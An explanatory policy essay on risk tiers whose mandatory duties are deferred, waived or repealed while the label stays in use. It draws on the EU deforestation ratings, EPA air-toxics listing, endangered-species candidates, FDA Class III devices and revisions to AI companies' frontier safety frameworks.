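# Risk tiers that outlast their mandatory safeguards, from medical devices to frontier AI

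## What a risk tier is and how it can lose its duties

In May 2025 the European Commission rated countries as high, standard or low risk under the European Union's deforestation law. The four high-risk countries are Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The rating decides how strictly companies must check the cocoa, coffee, soy, palm oil or beef they import from a country. But the EU had already postponed those checks by a year, the trade outlet Food Ingredients First reported the week the ratings came out.

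The EU then postponed them again. WiseTech Academy's *The EU extends the application of the EUDR Regulation until December 2026* gives the new dates as 30 December 2026 for most companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest. When Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) appeared on 30 October 2026, the ratings were about seventeen months old and no importer yet had to carry out the checks attached to them.

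A risk tier is a named category, such as Class III, high-risk or Critical, in which a regulator or company places a product, site, firm or AI model according to its danger. A duty is something that someone must or must not do because of what is in a tier. A hollowed tier is one that stays in use although its main duties no longer bind anyone, or do not yet do so. The EU's high-risk country rating has been a hollowed tier since it was published. Other examples include Class III medical devices in the United States, many of which reached patients without the full review meant for them, and the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

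A tier can lose its duties because legal texts usually define the tier in one statement and impose the duties in another. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) proposed a scheme for breaking such texts into parts, and *The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023) describes its current form. The 2023 paper distinguishes constitutive statements, which define things, from regulative statements, which direct someone's behaviour. It takes its examples from rules that protect New York City's water supply. A constitutive statement defines "effluent" as water that flows out from a treatment process. A regulative statement requires the owners of existing wastewater plants to submit an operations and maintenance plan within a year or lose their licence to operate. A legislator could repeal that requirement without changing the definition of "effluent", and could likewise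 repeal the duties attached to "high-risk" without changing what the term means.

### Six facts that show whether a tier binds

Whether a tier binds anyone on a given day depends on six facts: what triggers it, whom it binds, what they must do, from what date, who enforces it, and what follows a breach. The wastewater rule states all six in one sentence. The owner of an existing plant must file the plan within one year of the rules taking effect, and a government department enforces this by suspending the licence.

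The trigger for a rule is easy to confuse with the party that must obey it. Legal scholar Cary Coglianese's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) gives the example of a limit on pollution from any one smokestack, where the smokestack triggers the rule but the factory has to obey it. Trigger and party are further apart with country ratings, since Myanmar's rating triggers the stricter checks that an importer in Rotterdam has to carry out.

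There is some dispute about how much the last of the six facts matters. In Crawford and Ostrom's scheme, the "or else", meaning the penalty for breaking a rule, separates a rule from a norm. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) questions that distinction because people often do not know the penalty and act for emotional reasons instead. A duty without a penalty may therefore still have some effect, so anyone judging a tier has to look at how people behave as well as the written duties.

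To see how the test works, suppose a country's fire law puts every warehouse with more than ten tonnes of lithium batteries in "Category Red". Shortly before the category's duties begin, parliament postpones them by three years.

| Fact | Before the deferral | After the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the tier | More than ten tonnes of lithium batteries in one warehouse | Unchanged |
| Whom it binds | The warehouse operator | The same operator, but only from 2030 |
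| What they must do | Install sprinklers and fire walls, or remove the batteries | Unchanged |
| From what date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2030 |
| Who enforces it | The national fire inspectorate | The inspectorate, but only from 2030 |
| What follows a breach | A fine, then closure | Nothing until 2030 |

Parliament has changed only one date, but an inspector who finds no sprinklers in a Red warehouse in June 2028 can do nothing about it, even though the building is still on the official list and still has the red sign on its door. Suppose the law also requires operators to register their stock, and parliament left the date for that duty alone. Part of the tier is then binding, but Category Red is still hollow in June 2028 because the duty that would control a fire is not in force. The test therefore has to be applied to each duty separately, for a particular day.

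### Five ways duties disappear while the label stays

Deferral postpones the date from which a duty applies while the tier stays defined. The duty remains law and will start to bind without any further decision, so deferral looks like the mildest of the five ways. But a legislature that has moved a date once can move it again, as the EU did with its deforestation law, and companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare.

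Repeal is more straightforward. A legislature, an agency or a company deletes the duty and leaves the definition in place. Someone has to decide on a repeal, and usually defend it, whereas a duty can lapse without any decision. Some laws carry an expiry date, and if the legislature doesn't renew one in time, the duty ends or the agency loses its power to enforce it, even though the sites on the list are as dangerous as before.

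A waiver leaves the duty in force for the tier as a whole but lets particular members escape it. An easier substitute route has much the same result. Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021), in *Unrules*, divide such escapes in United States federal law into two kinds. Carveouts are exceptions for a whole category, written into the rule when an authority adopts or amends it. Dispensations are granted afterwards, case by case; the Secretary of Homeland Security, for example, waived more than two dozen laws to speed the building of a wall on the Mexican border. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of a substitute route. Aviation rules require a manufacturer to test every key component of a new line of aircraft, but Boeing used an abbreviated process for an amended design, which typically takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new type. In 2018, 73% of new drugs in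 the United States came through programmes that skip or shorten major steps of the review.

Coglianese and colleagues accept that such routes can make regulation fairer and cheaper, but they worry that the routes are common and that little stops an agency from using them. By their count, federal law contains about one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They think this underestimates how often obligations are lifted, because agencies seldom publish individual waivers in the sources the study searched. An agency also faces more procedure and closer court review when it imposes a duty than when it lifts one. This imbalance matters for hollowed tiers because officials can relieve companies of a duty fairly quietly, without having to change the tier's label.

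The remaining way is to replace a duty with a goal or a recommendation. Operators of Red warehouses "must install" sprinklers in one version of the law and "should aim to install" them in the next. The rest of the table could stay the same, but the inspectorate would have nothing to enforce, because an operator who tried to install sprinklers and failed would have broken no rule.

### Narrowing, abolishing and revising a tier

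Narrowing a tier resembles these changes but differs from them, because it takes some things out of the tier and leaves the duties on whatever remains. Mondaq's *Deforestation Regulation officially postponed again* records that when the EU amended its deforestation law in December 2025, it removed certain printed products, such as books and newspapers, from the law's scope. Narrowing can do a great deal of harm. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from certain water-pollution requirements. Coglianese and colleagues recount that for decades afterwards ships discharged ballast water into the Great Lakes and brought in zebra mussels, which still clog municipal pipes there. The requirements still applied to other polluters, so the exemption was a gap in a working rule. The difference between narrowing a tier and removing its duties becomes less clear once an exception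 covers most of what the tier contains.

Abolishing a tier removes both its label and its duties. That may be reckless policy, but nobody will later see the label and assume that safeguards apply.

A single amendment can do several of these things at once. The December 2025 amendment to the deforestation law narrowed its scope, simplified compliance and extended the deadlines, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU Deforestation Regulation Reset* (2026). The simplification included a substitute route for certain micro and small enterprises, which need to file only a one-time declaration, according to CMS's *EU resets the countdown on the EUDR*. Asking which duty changed, for whom, and until when is more useful than asking whether such an amendment "weakened the law".

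The hardest distinction is between losing a duty and improving it. If the fire inspectorate drops its sprinkler requirement because it has found a system that puts out battery fires faster, and makes that system compulsory, Category Red has not lost a duty. The replacement has a date, an enforcer and a penalty, and it deals with the same danger at least as well. An outsider can check the date and the penalty by reading the new text. Judging whether the new safeguard works as well as the old one requires technical evidence, and the body that made the change often holds most of it.

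### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have written tiers for themselves since 2023. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its most capable AI models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and on responding to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies with one. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a version of Meta's policy under which the company could release a "moderate" model with suitable safeguards, could not release a "high" one, and had to stop developing a "critical" one. An if-then commitment is the promise that ties the threshold to the action. *If-Then Commitments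 for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment by Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explains that if a model has a given capability, given safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development until they are. In its main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it.

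Under the six-fact test, an if-then commitment states a trigger, a responsible company and an action. It has no calendar date, because the duty begins when a model reaches the threshold, and as a rule the company that would bear the cost decides whether that has happened. Unless a law intervenes, the same company also enforces the commitment against itself. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable "systemic risk tiers", but the developer still chooses the thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies have done so ad hoc and with limited justification, and common minimum thresholds would carry credible consequences only once someone could enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's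 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth". However, the *International AI Safety Report* records that in 2025 several developers tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

Companies can also rewrite these documents whenever they like. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives an example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, xAI's framework included a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify". According to the same study, outsiders struggle to tell whether a change adapts a duty or weakens it unless there is a log of changes and the reasons for them.

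Zhu (2026) has since tried to measure the problem in *Silent Revision*, comparing twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. Of 306 commitments that changed in substance, 75% were weakened, removed, or moved to a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations. That percentage excludes 173 new commitments the companies added. Where a company published an account of its revision, a reader relying on that account alone could not have identified 64% of the changes. The figure falls to 30% if the account gets credit for naming just the general class of commitment. On the stricter measure, 70% of weakenings could not be identified, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

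AI models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded independently. When he used different models, the results changed by a few points but kept the same direction. The more important limit is that he counted changes in wording. A company may loosen a sentence because it has learned that the old safeguard achieved little, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

### Signalling, liability and public trust

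A label without duties can still affect how people behave. A tier can work as a costly signal, one that is credible because companies without the quality it advertises would find it too burdensome to send. Once the duties go, a careless company can use the label as easily as a careful one. The label can also affect legal liability. A company that has put its own product in a severe tier has left a record that it knew of the danger, but a company that has deleted a duty from its framework can no longer breach that duty under a law like Senate Bill 53. People who see an alarming label followed by no action may trust the next one less, or may keep relying on protection that no longer exists.

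Specialists, at least, seem to have noticed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the Future of Life Institute's July review, whose panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Because they read these documents more or less for a living, their opinion is poor evidence of what the wider public believes.

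## 1970 to 2016: air pollutants left unlisted and species left waiting

A risk tier can fail even while its duties are in force. If listing something in the tier triggers an expensive duty, the responsible agency can avoid that duty by listing almost nothing. This happened in the United States with hazardous air pollutants after 1970. A related problem arose under the country's endangered species law, where officials found that hundreds of species deserved protection but lawfully postponed it without setting a date.

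### A one-year clock for hazardous air pollutants

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants, substances that contribute to deaths or serious illness. Once EPA listed a substance, it had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 days to make them final. The limits had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety", and the Act did not explicitly allow EPA to consider cost. Citizens could sue EPA for missing a deadline.

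Listing a pollutant therefore created a duty, a deadline and a means of enforcement. The weak point was the decision to list. Graham (1985) observed in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* that the Act set no deadline for this decision and gave no guidance on how much evidence it required.

The health standard was also hard to meet. Scientists could not identify a safe level of exposure to substances that cause cancer, so an ample margin of safety might mean no emissions at all. EPA faced this problem in 1975 with vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastics. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described EPA's response in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). EPA warned that banning all emissions could close an entire industry, and instead set a limit that plants could meet with the best available equipment,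 which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing a tighter limit in 1977, with zero emissions as an eventual goal. It took no final action for more than seven years and then withdrew the proposal.

Between 1970 and 1990 EPA listed only eight pollutants, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). They were asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radioactive substances, arsenic and coke oven emissions. EPA set limits for seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* (2002). Yet in 1977 it had drawn up its own list of 37 priority candidates.

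### Why EPA listed so few

There is fairly direct evidence that the duty discouraged listing. Graham cites an account that EPA delayed listing vinyl chloride from May 1974 to December 1975 because it wanted to avoid the deadlines. EPA then proposed emission limits on the same day it listed the chemical. It had no limits ready when it listed benzene in 1977, and environmental groups later sued over the delay. Some staff felt that the agency "got burned on benzene". Graham found that by the mid-1980s EPA seemed to be waiting to list known carcinogens until it had limits ready to propose.

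EPA also created a label that did not trigger the deadline for setting emission limits. In 1983 it promised Congress that by the end of 1985 it would decide whether to regulate another 20 to 25 substances. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that work in *Status of EPA's Efforts To Regulate Chemical Substances As Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1985). EPA had begun to issue a "notice of intent to list", in which it told the public that a substance probably belonged on the list without obliging anyone to act. An EPA official told the auditors that one benefit of the notice was extra time, because emission limits could take two to four years to develop. By September 1985 EPA had announced that it meant to regulate five substances but had formally listed only coke-oven emissions. For the other four, chromium, carbon tetrachloride, chloroform and ethylene oxide, it had published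 a notice of intent or said that it would.

The notice was in effect a tier without mandatory safeguards, alongside the binding one. Such a label may still do some good. Benzene emissions from some plants fell substantially in the seven years between benzene's listing and the first final limits. Graham attributed the drop mainly to economic conditions, but thought the listing might have prompted some plants to act.

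EPA argued that nobody could do the work in the time allowed. It needed about two years to propose limits and at least another year to make them final. Before listing a pollutant, it also spent one to two years on a health assessment, which an outside scientific board then reviewed. By June 1983 EPA had started assessments for 19 of its 37 candidates, and the board had approved two. The Act did not require such thorough assessments, but GAO's *Delays in EPA's Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1983) records that EPA expected fierce resistance from industry and wanted the best possible health case to avoid being sued. The difficulty of imposing the limits that had to follow a listing had therefore led EPA to require stronger evidence before listing a pollutant.

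Graham called the deadlines "ludicrous" and pointed out that every head of EPA, whatever their party, had run the programme ineffectively. His sympathy for the agency deserves some caution, because EPA had paid for his research and he wanted the law to let it weigh costs against benefits. But EPA officials' statements to GAO about the notices support his account of the delayed listings.

Mendeloff had already argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) that overly strict standards are one reason regulators control too few toxic substances. Anthropic has since said something similar about the thresholds in its earlier safety policy. Environmental groups saw the connection too. According to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, they pressed EPA to list many more chemicals and were willing to accept limits based on the best available technology in exchange.

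Strictness does not explain everything, however. Under President Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, the agency listed nothing, proposed no limits and finished none from March 1981 until she resigned in 1983. Her predecessors had achieved at least a little under the same law. In the 1987 vinyl chloride ruling, the court rejected EPA's practice of looking only at available technology, but it also held that the Act did not require zero emissions when scientists could find no safe level. That removed the outcome EPA had most reason to fear, yet the list, which had eight entries in August 1985, still had eight in 1990. The deadlines had not changed and three years is a short time, but fear of a zero-emission standard was probably only part of the problem.

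### Congress writes the list

In 1990 Congress listed about 190 pollutants in the law itself, taking most of the decision about which ones to regulate away from EPA. It also changed the standard, requiring EPA to first set limits based on what the cleanest plants already achieved. Existing plants had to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12% in their category, and new plants had to match the best-controlled similar plant. EPA considered health at a second stage, when it had to review the risk that remained.

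The law gave EPA until November 2000 to cover all 174 categories of large industrial source that the agency had identified. It also contained a penalty for delay, known as the "hammer". If EPA was more than 18 months late, plants in the remaining categories would have to apply to their state governments for individual limits.

GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006) found that EPA had finished setting limits for large sources in 2004, four years late, through 96 separate rules. For small sources such as dry cleaners, which produced about a third of toxic emissions, EPA had issued only 16 of 70 required standards. The amendments had set 453 requirements for EPA. Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006) reports that EPA had met 12 on time and 202 late, and that another 89 were overdue.

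That is a poor record for meeting deadlines, but EPA had done far less in the previous twenty years. This supports EPA's complaint that the standards were unworkable, as does a failed attempt from 1977. Congress ordered EPA that year to decide within one or two years whether four more pollutants were hazardous, but left the strict standard and the 180-day deadlines in place. EPA did not list and regulate any of the four in time. Extra deadlines achieved little until Congress combined them with a standard that EPA could meet. However, Congress also took over the listing in 1990, and that may have mattered as much as the new standard.

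Congress had added the hammer so that delay would have consequences, but they were so expensive that EPA postponed them. When the hammer was due to take effect in May 2002, EPA had still not issued final limits for 56 categories. The Congressional Research Service used business estimates to calculate that individual limits for some 84,000 facilities could cost between $840 million and $4.2 billion. EPA was spending about $17 million a year on writing the limits. A month before the date, it gave plants two more years to submit most of their applications, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued.

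EPA's other defence, a shortage of money, is harder to accept in full. Its spending on toxic air pollutants fell from 18% or 19% of its clean-air funding in 2000–2003 to 12% in 2005, while many legal requirements remained unmet. EPA thought that programmes against smog and similar pollution would do more for public health, which may well be true. But it had not estimated what the remaining work would cost, so Congress could not easily judge whether the budget was too small. Senior officials told GAO that outside groups largely set the programme's agenda by suing over missed deadlines. EPA also lacked reliable data on how far its rules had reduced the risk to health, so the 96 rules do little to show how much safer people became.

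The health review was also weaker than it sounded. If a plant's emissions still gave the most exposed person an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the law provided that EPA "shall promulgate standards". Plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals exceeded that level, but after its review EPA readopted its existing limits because it judged that nobody faced a risk above 100 in a million. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2008, so EPA had to make a rule when the one-in-a-million threshold was crossed, but it did not have to make the limits stricter.

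Congress's list has proved hard to extend. In June 2020, for the first time since 1990, EPA granted a petition to add a pollutant, 1-bromopropane, a decade after receiving the request (EPA 2020). When EPA formally added the chemical, it said the law set no particular time frame for limiting emissions from the facilities that release it, E&E News reported. Under the 1970 law, by contrast, listing a pollutant had triggered a deadline, though one that was too short.

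### Species that qualify for protection and wait

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects a species once the government lists it as threatened or endangered. The US Fish and Wildlife Service handles most listings. When someone petitions to list a species, the law allows about two years for the whole process. In 1982 Congress formalised a third answer besides yes and no, "warranted but precluded", which means that the species merits listing but the Service has more urgent listing work to do first. The species then becomes a candidate and, as the campaign group WildEarth Guardians points out, has no legal protection under the Act.

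This deferral has no end date, because the Service has to review each finding every year but can repeat the same answer indefinitely. In any single year, waiting is easier than listing the species, since repeating the answer takes an entry in an annual notice, while listing takes a full rule and may bring a fight with landowners or industry.

Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald (2016), in *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing*, found that 1,338 species spent a median of 12.1 years under review between 1973 and 2014. Plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates. The study covered only species that were eventually listed, so it left out those that were still waiting or had died out. Because it covered listed species in general, 12.1 years is also an imperfect measure of how long candidates waited. The Center for Biological Diversity (2016), a campaign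 group that often sues the Service, employs one of the three authors.

Figures for candidates alone come from the campaign groups. In 2011 WildEarth Guardians said that 57 species had been on the candidate list for more than 30 years, according to Courthouse News. The same article gives the Center for Biological Diversity's estimate that at least 24 species had gone extinct while waiting. Some of these may have been beyond saving when they became candidates, so the estimate does not show how many would have survived with protection.

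### What court deadlines changed

WildEarth Guardians and the Center for Biological Diversity both sued the Fish and Wildlife Service over missed deadlines, and the Service settled with them in 2011. The first settlement gave the Service until 30 September 2016 to either propose each of 251 candidate species for listing or decide against listing it, SEJournal reported. In return, WildEarth Guardians agreed to hold off on new lawsuits. The settlement with the Center for Biological Diversity reinforced this plan and brought the total to more than 700 species, with decisions due by 2018. Neither settlement guaranteed that a species would be listed, a point *Fish and Wildlife Service Settles Lawsuits on Listing Deadlines* (National Law Review, 2011) made about the second. A federal court approved both in September 2011.

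By December 2015 only 60 species remained on the candidate list, the fewest since it began in the 1970s, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Number of Species on Waiting List for Endangered Species Act Protection* (2015). The drop reflects the Service's decisions, including decisions not to list some species, so it does not measure how many gained protection. Some species had waited for decades, but once each had a court-enforceable deadline, the Service dealt with most of the list in little more than four years.

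This weakens the Service's claim that it lacked the resources to act, but does not refute it. Puckett and colleagues found that the Service listed more species in years when it had a larger listing budget. After accounting for money, they found that the number also varied with the policies of the time, which largely followed changes of president. According to a Center for Biological Diversity statement carried by Common Dreams (2016), the government protected an average of 62 species a year under President Clinton, 62 in all during President George W. Bush's eight years, and 31 a year under President Obama. The Service also routinely asked for far less money than it needed, according to the statement, and had since 1998 requested a legal cap on its listing budget. A cap stops listing work from taking money from the agency's other programmes, but requesting one made the shortage partly the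 Service's own choice.

The shortage still led to delays elsewhere. In August 2016, just before the deadline for the 251 candidates, the Center announced that it would sue over another 417 species. Its *Lawsuit Launched to Speed Endangered Species Act Protection for 417 Species* (2016) accuses the Service of failing to make the required findings on them. Similarly, court orders on benzene, arsenic and radioactive substances in the 1980s had taken EPA staff away from pollutants that the agency had not yet listed. At both agencies, enforceable deadlines sped up the cases they covered but contributed to delays in cases without a court date.

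## 1976 to 2016: high-risk medical devices sold without premarket approval

EPA kept its list of hazardous air pollutants short partly because listing a pollutant triggered a deadline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could put a type of medical device in Class III, the highest of three risk classes, without triggering one, provided that type was already on sale in 1976. Pacemakers and metal hip joints were therefore in Class III for years while new models reached patients without premarket approval, through a review that FDA also used for lower-risk devices such as powered bone drills.

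### Three classes and an exception to the third

Until 1976, federal law required approval of new drugs but left the regulation of new medical devices largely to the states. About 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, between 1970 and 1974, and by the middle of 1975 it had been linked to 16 deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The Supreme Court recounts this history in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

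The Amendments sort devices by risk and by how much regulators know about controlling it. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls like accurate labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, may also need special controls, such as a performance standard. Class III is for devices that support life, matter substantially to health or may pose an unreasonable risk of injury, when there is too little information to show that general and special controls would make them safe.

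Premarket approval was supposed to supply that evidence. The maker has to give FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with data from patients. FDA also inspects the factory and reviews the label. After approval, the maker needs FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

Congress made two exceptions. Devices already on the market could stay there until FDA called for applications for their type, because hospitals could not stop using every existing pacemaker while FDA worked through the applications. That exception alone would have given the makers of old devices a monopoly, so Congress also allowed new devices onto the market if they were "substantially equivalent" to old ones. A maker claims equivalence by notifying FDA under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so the route is called 510(k).

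The reviewer of a 510(k) submission compares the new device with a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The predicate may have entered the market the same way. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) points out that a reviewer in 2008 could be comparing a new device with the twentieth version of something sold before 1976. The first version may never have been tested. When FDA sorted the old devices into classes, its advisers assessed the risks of each type of device, not individual products, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

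The scheme's weakness was that it set an earliest date on which makers could be required to apply for approval, but no latest date. Makers of an old type of Class III device had to apply 90 days after FDA called for applications, or 30 months after FDA had finally classified the type, whichever came later. The scheme specified a trigger, a responsible party and a penalty, but no maker had to apply until FDA acted.

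FDA and manufacturers both had financial reasons to leave high-risk devices in the 510(k) process. GAO reports that in 2005 an average 510(k) review cost FDA about $18,200, and an average premarket approval review cost about $870,000. In 2009 manufacturers paid a standard fee of $3,693 for a 510(k) review and $200,725 for a premarket approval review, not including the cost of any clinical trial.

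### Deadlines that did not end the deferral

Congress had expected FDA to finish reviewing Class III devices fairly quickly. But by 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had entered the market as equivalents, according to a House report cited in the Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). In 1990 the House put the share of new Class III devices entering this way at 80%.

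In 1990 Congress tried to force a decision with the Safe Medical Devices Act. FDA had to collect safety data from makers and decide by 1 December 1995 whether each remaining device type should stay in Class III or move to a lower class. For each type that stayed, FDA then had twelve months to set a schedule for requiring approval applications. The Act set no deadline for the applications themselves, and the House committee told FDA to take its limited resources into account.

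In 1994, FDA published a strategy that divided 117 device types into groups. The agency judged that 15 of the device types posed an unreasonably high risk to public health because serious questions about their safety or effectiveness were unresolved, and it planned to propose approval requirements for them by 1996. The strategy gave no completion dates. GAO checked the status of each group in October 2008.

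| FDA's view of the device types in 1994 | Types | Moved to a lower class | Approval required | Still open to 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably high risk | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Lesser risk, but not yet candidates for a lower class | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Strong candidates for a lower class | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Rarely or no longer used | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| All | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

FDA had dealt with 98 of the 117 types, but 39 of its 53 approval requirements applied to devices that hardly anyone used and for which it had expected few viable applications. Among the 73 types in ordinary use, FDA had required approval for 14 and moved 41 to a lower class. Moving a type to a lower class removes both the Class III label and the approval duty, so it does not leave a hollowed tier. The remaining 18, including four from the group that FDA had called unreasonably risky, kept the label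 without the duty.

In fiscal years 2003 to 2007, FDA reviewed 342 submissions for Class III devices through the 510(k) route and cleared 228 of them. Over the same period it granted 170 original premarket approvals. FDA flagged 66% of the 228 cleared devices in its databases as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk, compared with 25% of the Class II devices it cleared. Of the 228, 39 belonged to the unreasonably risky types.

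On these figures, about 57% of new Class III products went through 510(k), down from 80% in the 1990 report, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court noted that FDA authorised 3,148 devices through 510(k) in 2005 and granted premarket approval to only 32. But that 510(k) total covers all device classes, and GAO found only 31 Class III clearances in fiscal 2005.

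FDA's reviewers also seem to have been stricter with Class III submissions than with others. They found 29% of them not equivalent to their predicates, compared with 3% for the lower classes. The lighter route was therefore more than a formality, but reviewers were still testing only for equivalence.

Cost explains much of the delay. Reviewing all 342 submissions as approval applications would have cost FDA about $300 million at the 2005 rate, compared with about $6 million through 510(k). FDA officials told GAO that they would finish the job as resources and priorities allowed, and their parent department agreed with GAO's recommendation to act quickly, but neither gave a date. A shortage of money cannot explain, however, why FDA called for applications on 39 little-used types before it had settled the four most worrying ones. It more likely did so because nobody was selling enough of the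 little-used devices to resist.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, counted 25 Class III device types that could still use 510(k). GAO's 2009 count of 20 included only types with a recent clearance. The Institute urged FDA to give the unfinished work high priority. In the larger part of its study, on Class II devices, it recommended that Congress eventually replace 510(k) altogether. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that FDA and the industry both disagreed with that proposal.

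In July 2012, Congress let FDA require premarket approval for an old device type by administrative order, which was easier than issuing the full regulation previously needed. FDA still had to publish a proposal, hold a meeting of outside experts and consider public comments.

### Metal-on-metal hips, 1982 to 2016

In a total hip replacement, a ball fixed to a stem in the thighbone turns in a cup in the hip bone. In a metal-on-metal hip, both the ball and the cup are metal. Companies sold these hips before 1976, so the type qualified for the exception.

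In 1982 an expert panel advised FDA that a performance standard would be enough to make these hips safe, which would have put them in Class II. FDA decided there was too little information to support a standard and placed them in Class III in 1987, according to its later proposal in the Federal Register (2013). The stricter class had no practical effect on the makers. They could go on using 510(k), and FDA did not call for approval applications when the 30 months ran out in early 1990.

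The 1994 strategy listed metal-on-metal hips among the 15 unreasonably risky types. In August 2001 another panel recommended against moving them to a lower class, again because too little was known to write special controls. FDA rejected a petition for the lower class in 2002 and received a second in 2005. The 510(k) route stayed open while FDA considered the second petition, and FDA cleared 20 submissions for metal-on-metal hips through that route in fiscal years 2003 to 2007.

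FDA had found too little evidence to justify a lower class, but it still allowed new models onto the market through the 510(k) process. A maker had to show that its hip implant had the same purpose as an earlier one and either the same technology or changes that raised no different questions of safety. FDA did not require clinical data for most 510(k) submissions.

One of the hips that came through this route was the ASR total hip, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. The company cited data from the National Joint Registry of England and Wales showing that about 13% of patients with the ASR total hip had needed a second operation, or revision, within five years, as had about 12% of those with a related ASR resurfacing implant. In November 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay roughly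 $2.5 billion to settle around 8,000 claims from American patients.

FDA moved slowly even under the new procedure. In May 2011 it ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study patients who already had them and measure the concentration of metal in their blood. In January 2013 it proposed requiring premarket approval, and three years later it issued the final order, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016). Makers had until 18 May 2016 to apply, ten days short of forty years after Congress passed the Amendments. After that date, a hip without an application was legally "adulterated", so its maker had to stop selling it, and the government could seize it or prosecute those responsible.

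The order came more than five years after the ASR recall. FDA had labeled these hips Class III since 1987, so the label seems unlikely to have been an effective warning in the meantime.

### What premarket approval might have caught

Premarket approval would at least have required manufacturers to produce evidence. The 2001 panel found the existing information insufficient to establish special controls, so a company applying soon afterwards would probably have had to run a clinical trial. A poor result could have kept the hip off the market, and even a good one would have delayed its sale while surgeons learned more from the models already in use. FDA would also have inspected the factory before the first sale and controlled later design changes.

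A trial might not have revealed the ASR's failure rate. If failures accumulate evenly, 13% at five years means about 5% at two years, so about ten patients in a two-year trial of 200 would need a revision. If a rival hip failed half as often, a comparison group of the same size would have about five revisions. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, and reviewers might well have approved the ASR. A larger or longer trial would be more likely to detect the difference, but the Institute of Medicine notes that often too few patients use a device for a large premarket study to be feasible.

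Blood tests would not have settled the matter for a reviewer in 2006 either. More was known by 2016, but when asked to set a safe level of metal in patients' blood, FDA replied in that year's order that results varied between laboratories and that nobody had established a definite link between metal levels and patient outcomes.

The evidence DePuy cited for its recall came from a patient registry, which can reveal late failures in a device however it reached the market. The Institute judged FDA's own monitoring of devices after sale to be weak. Premarket approval was therefore a plausible way to keep some bad hips off the market, but a poor substitute for tracking the patients who received them.

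### Did the lighter route keep useful devices available?

Defenders of 510(k) have a reasonable case. In 1982 the head of FDA called it "a procompetition mechanism" that let firms quickly sell their own versions of older devices. Without it, companies in business before 1976 would have been protected from rivals for as long as the reviews took. Device makers' associations told GAO that the process was rigorous and let FDA ask for whatever information it needed.

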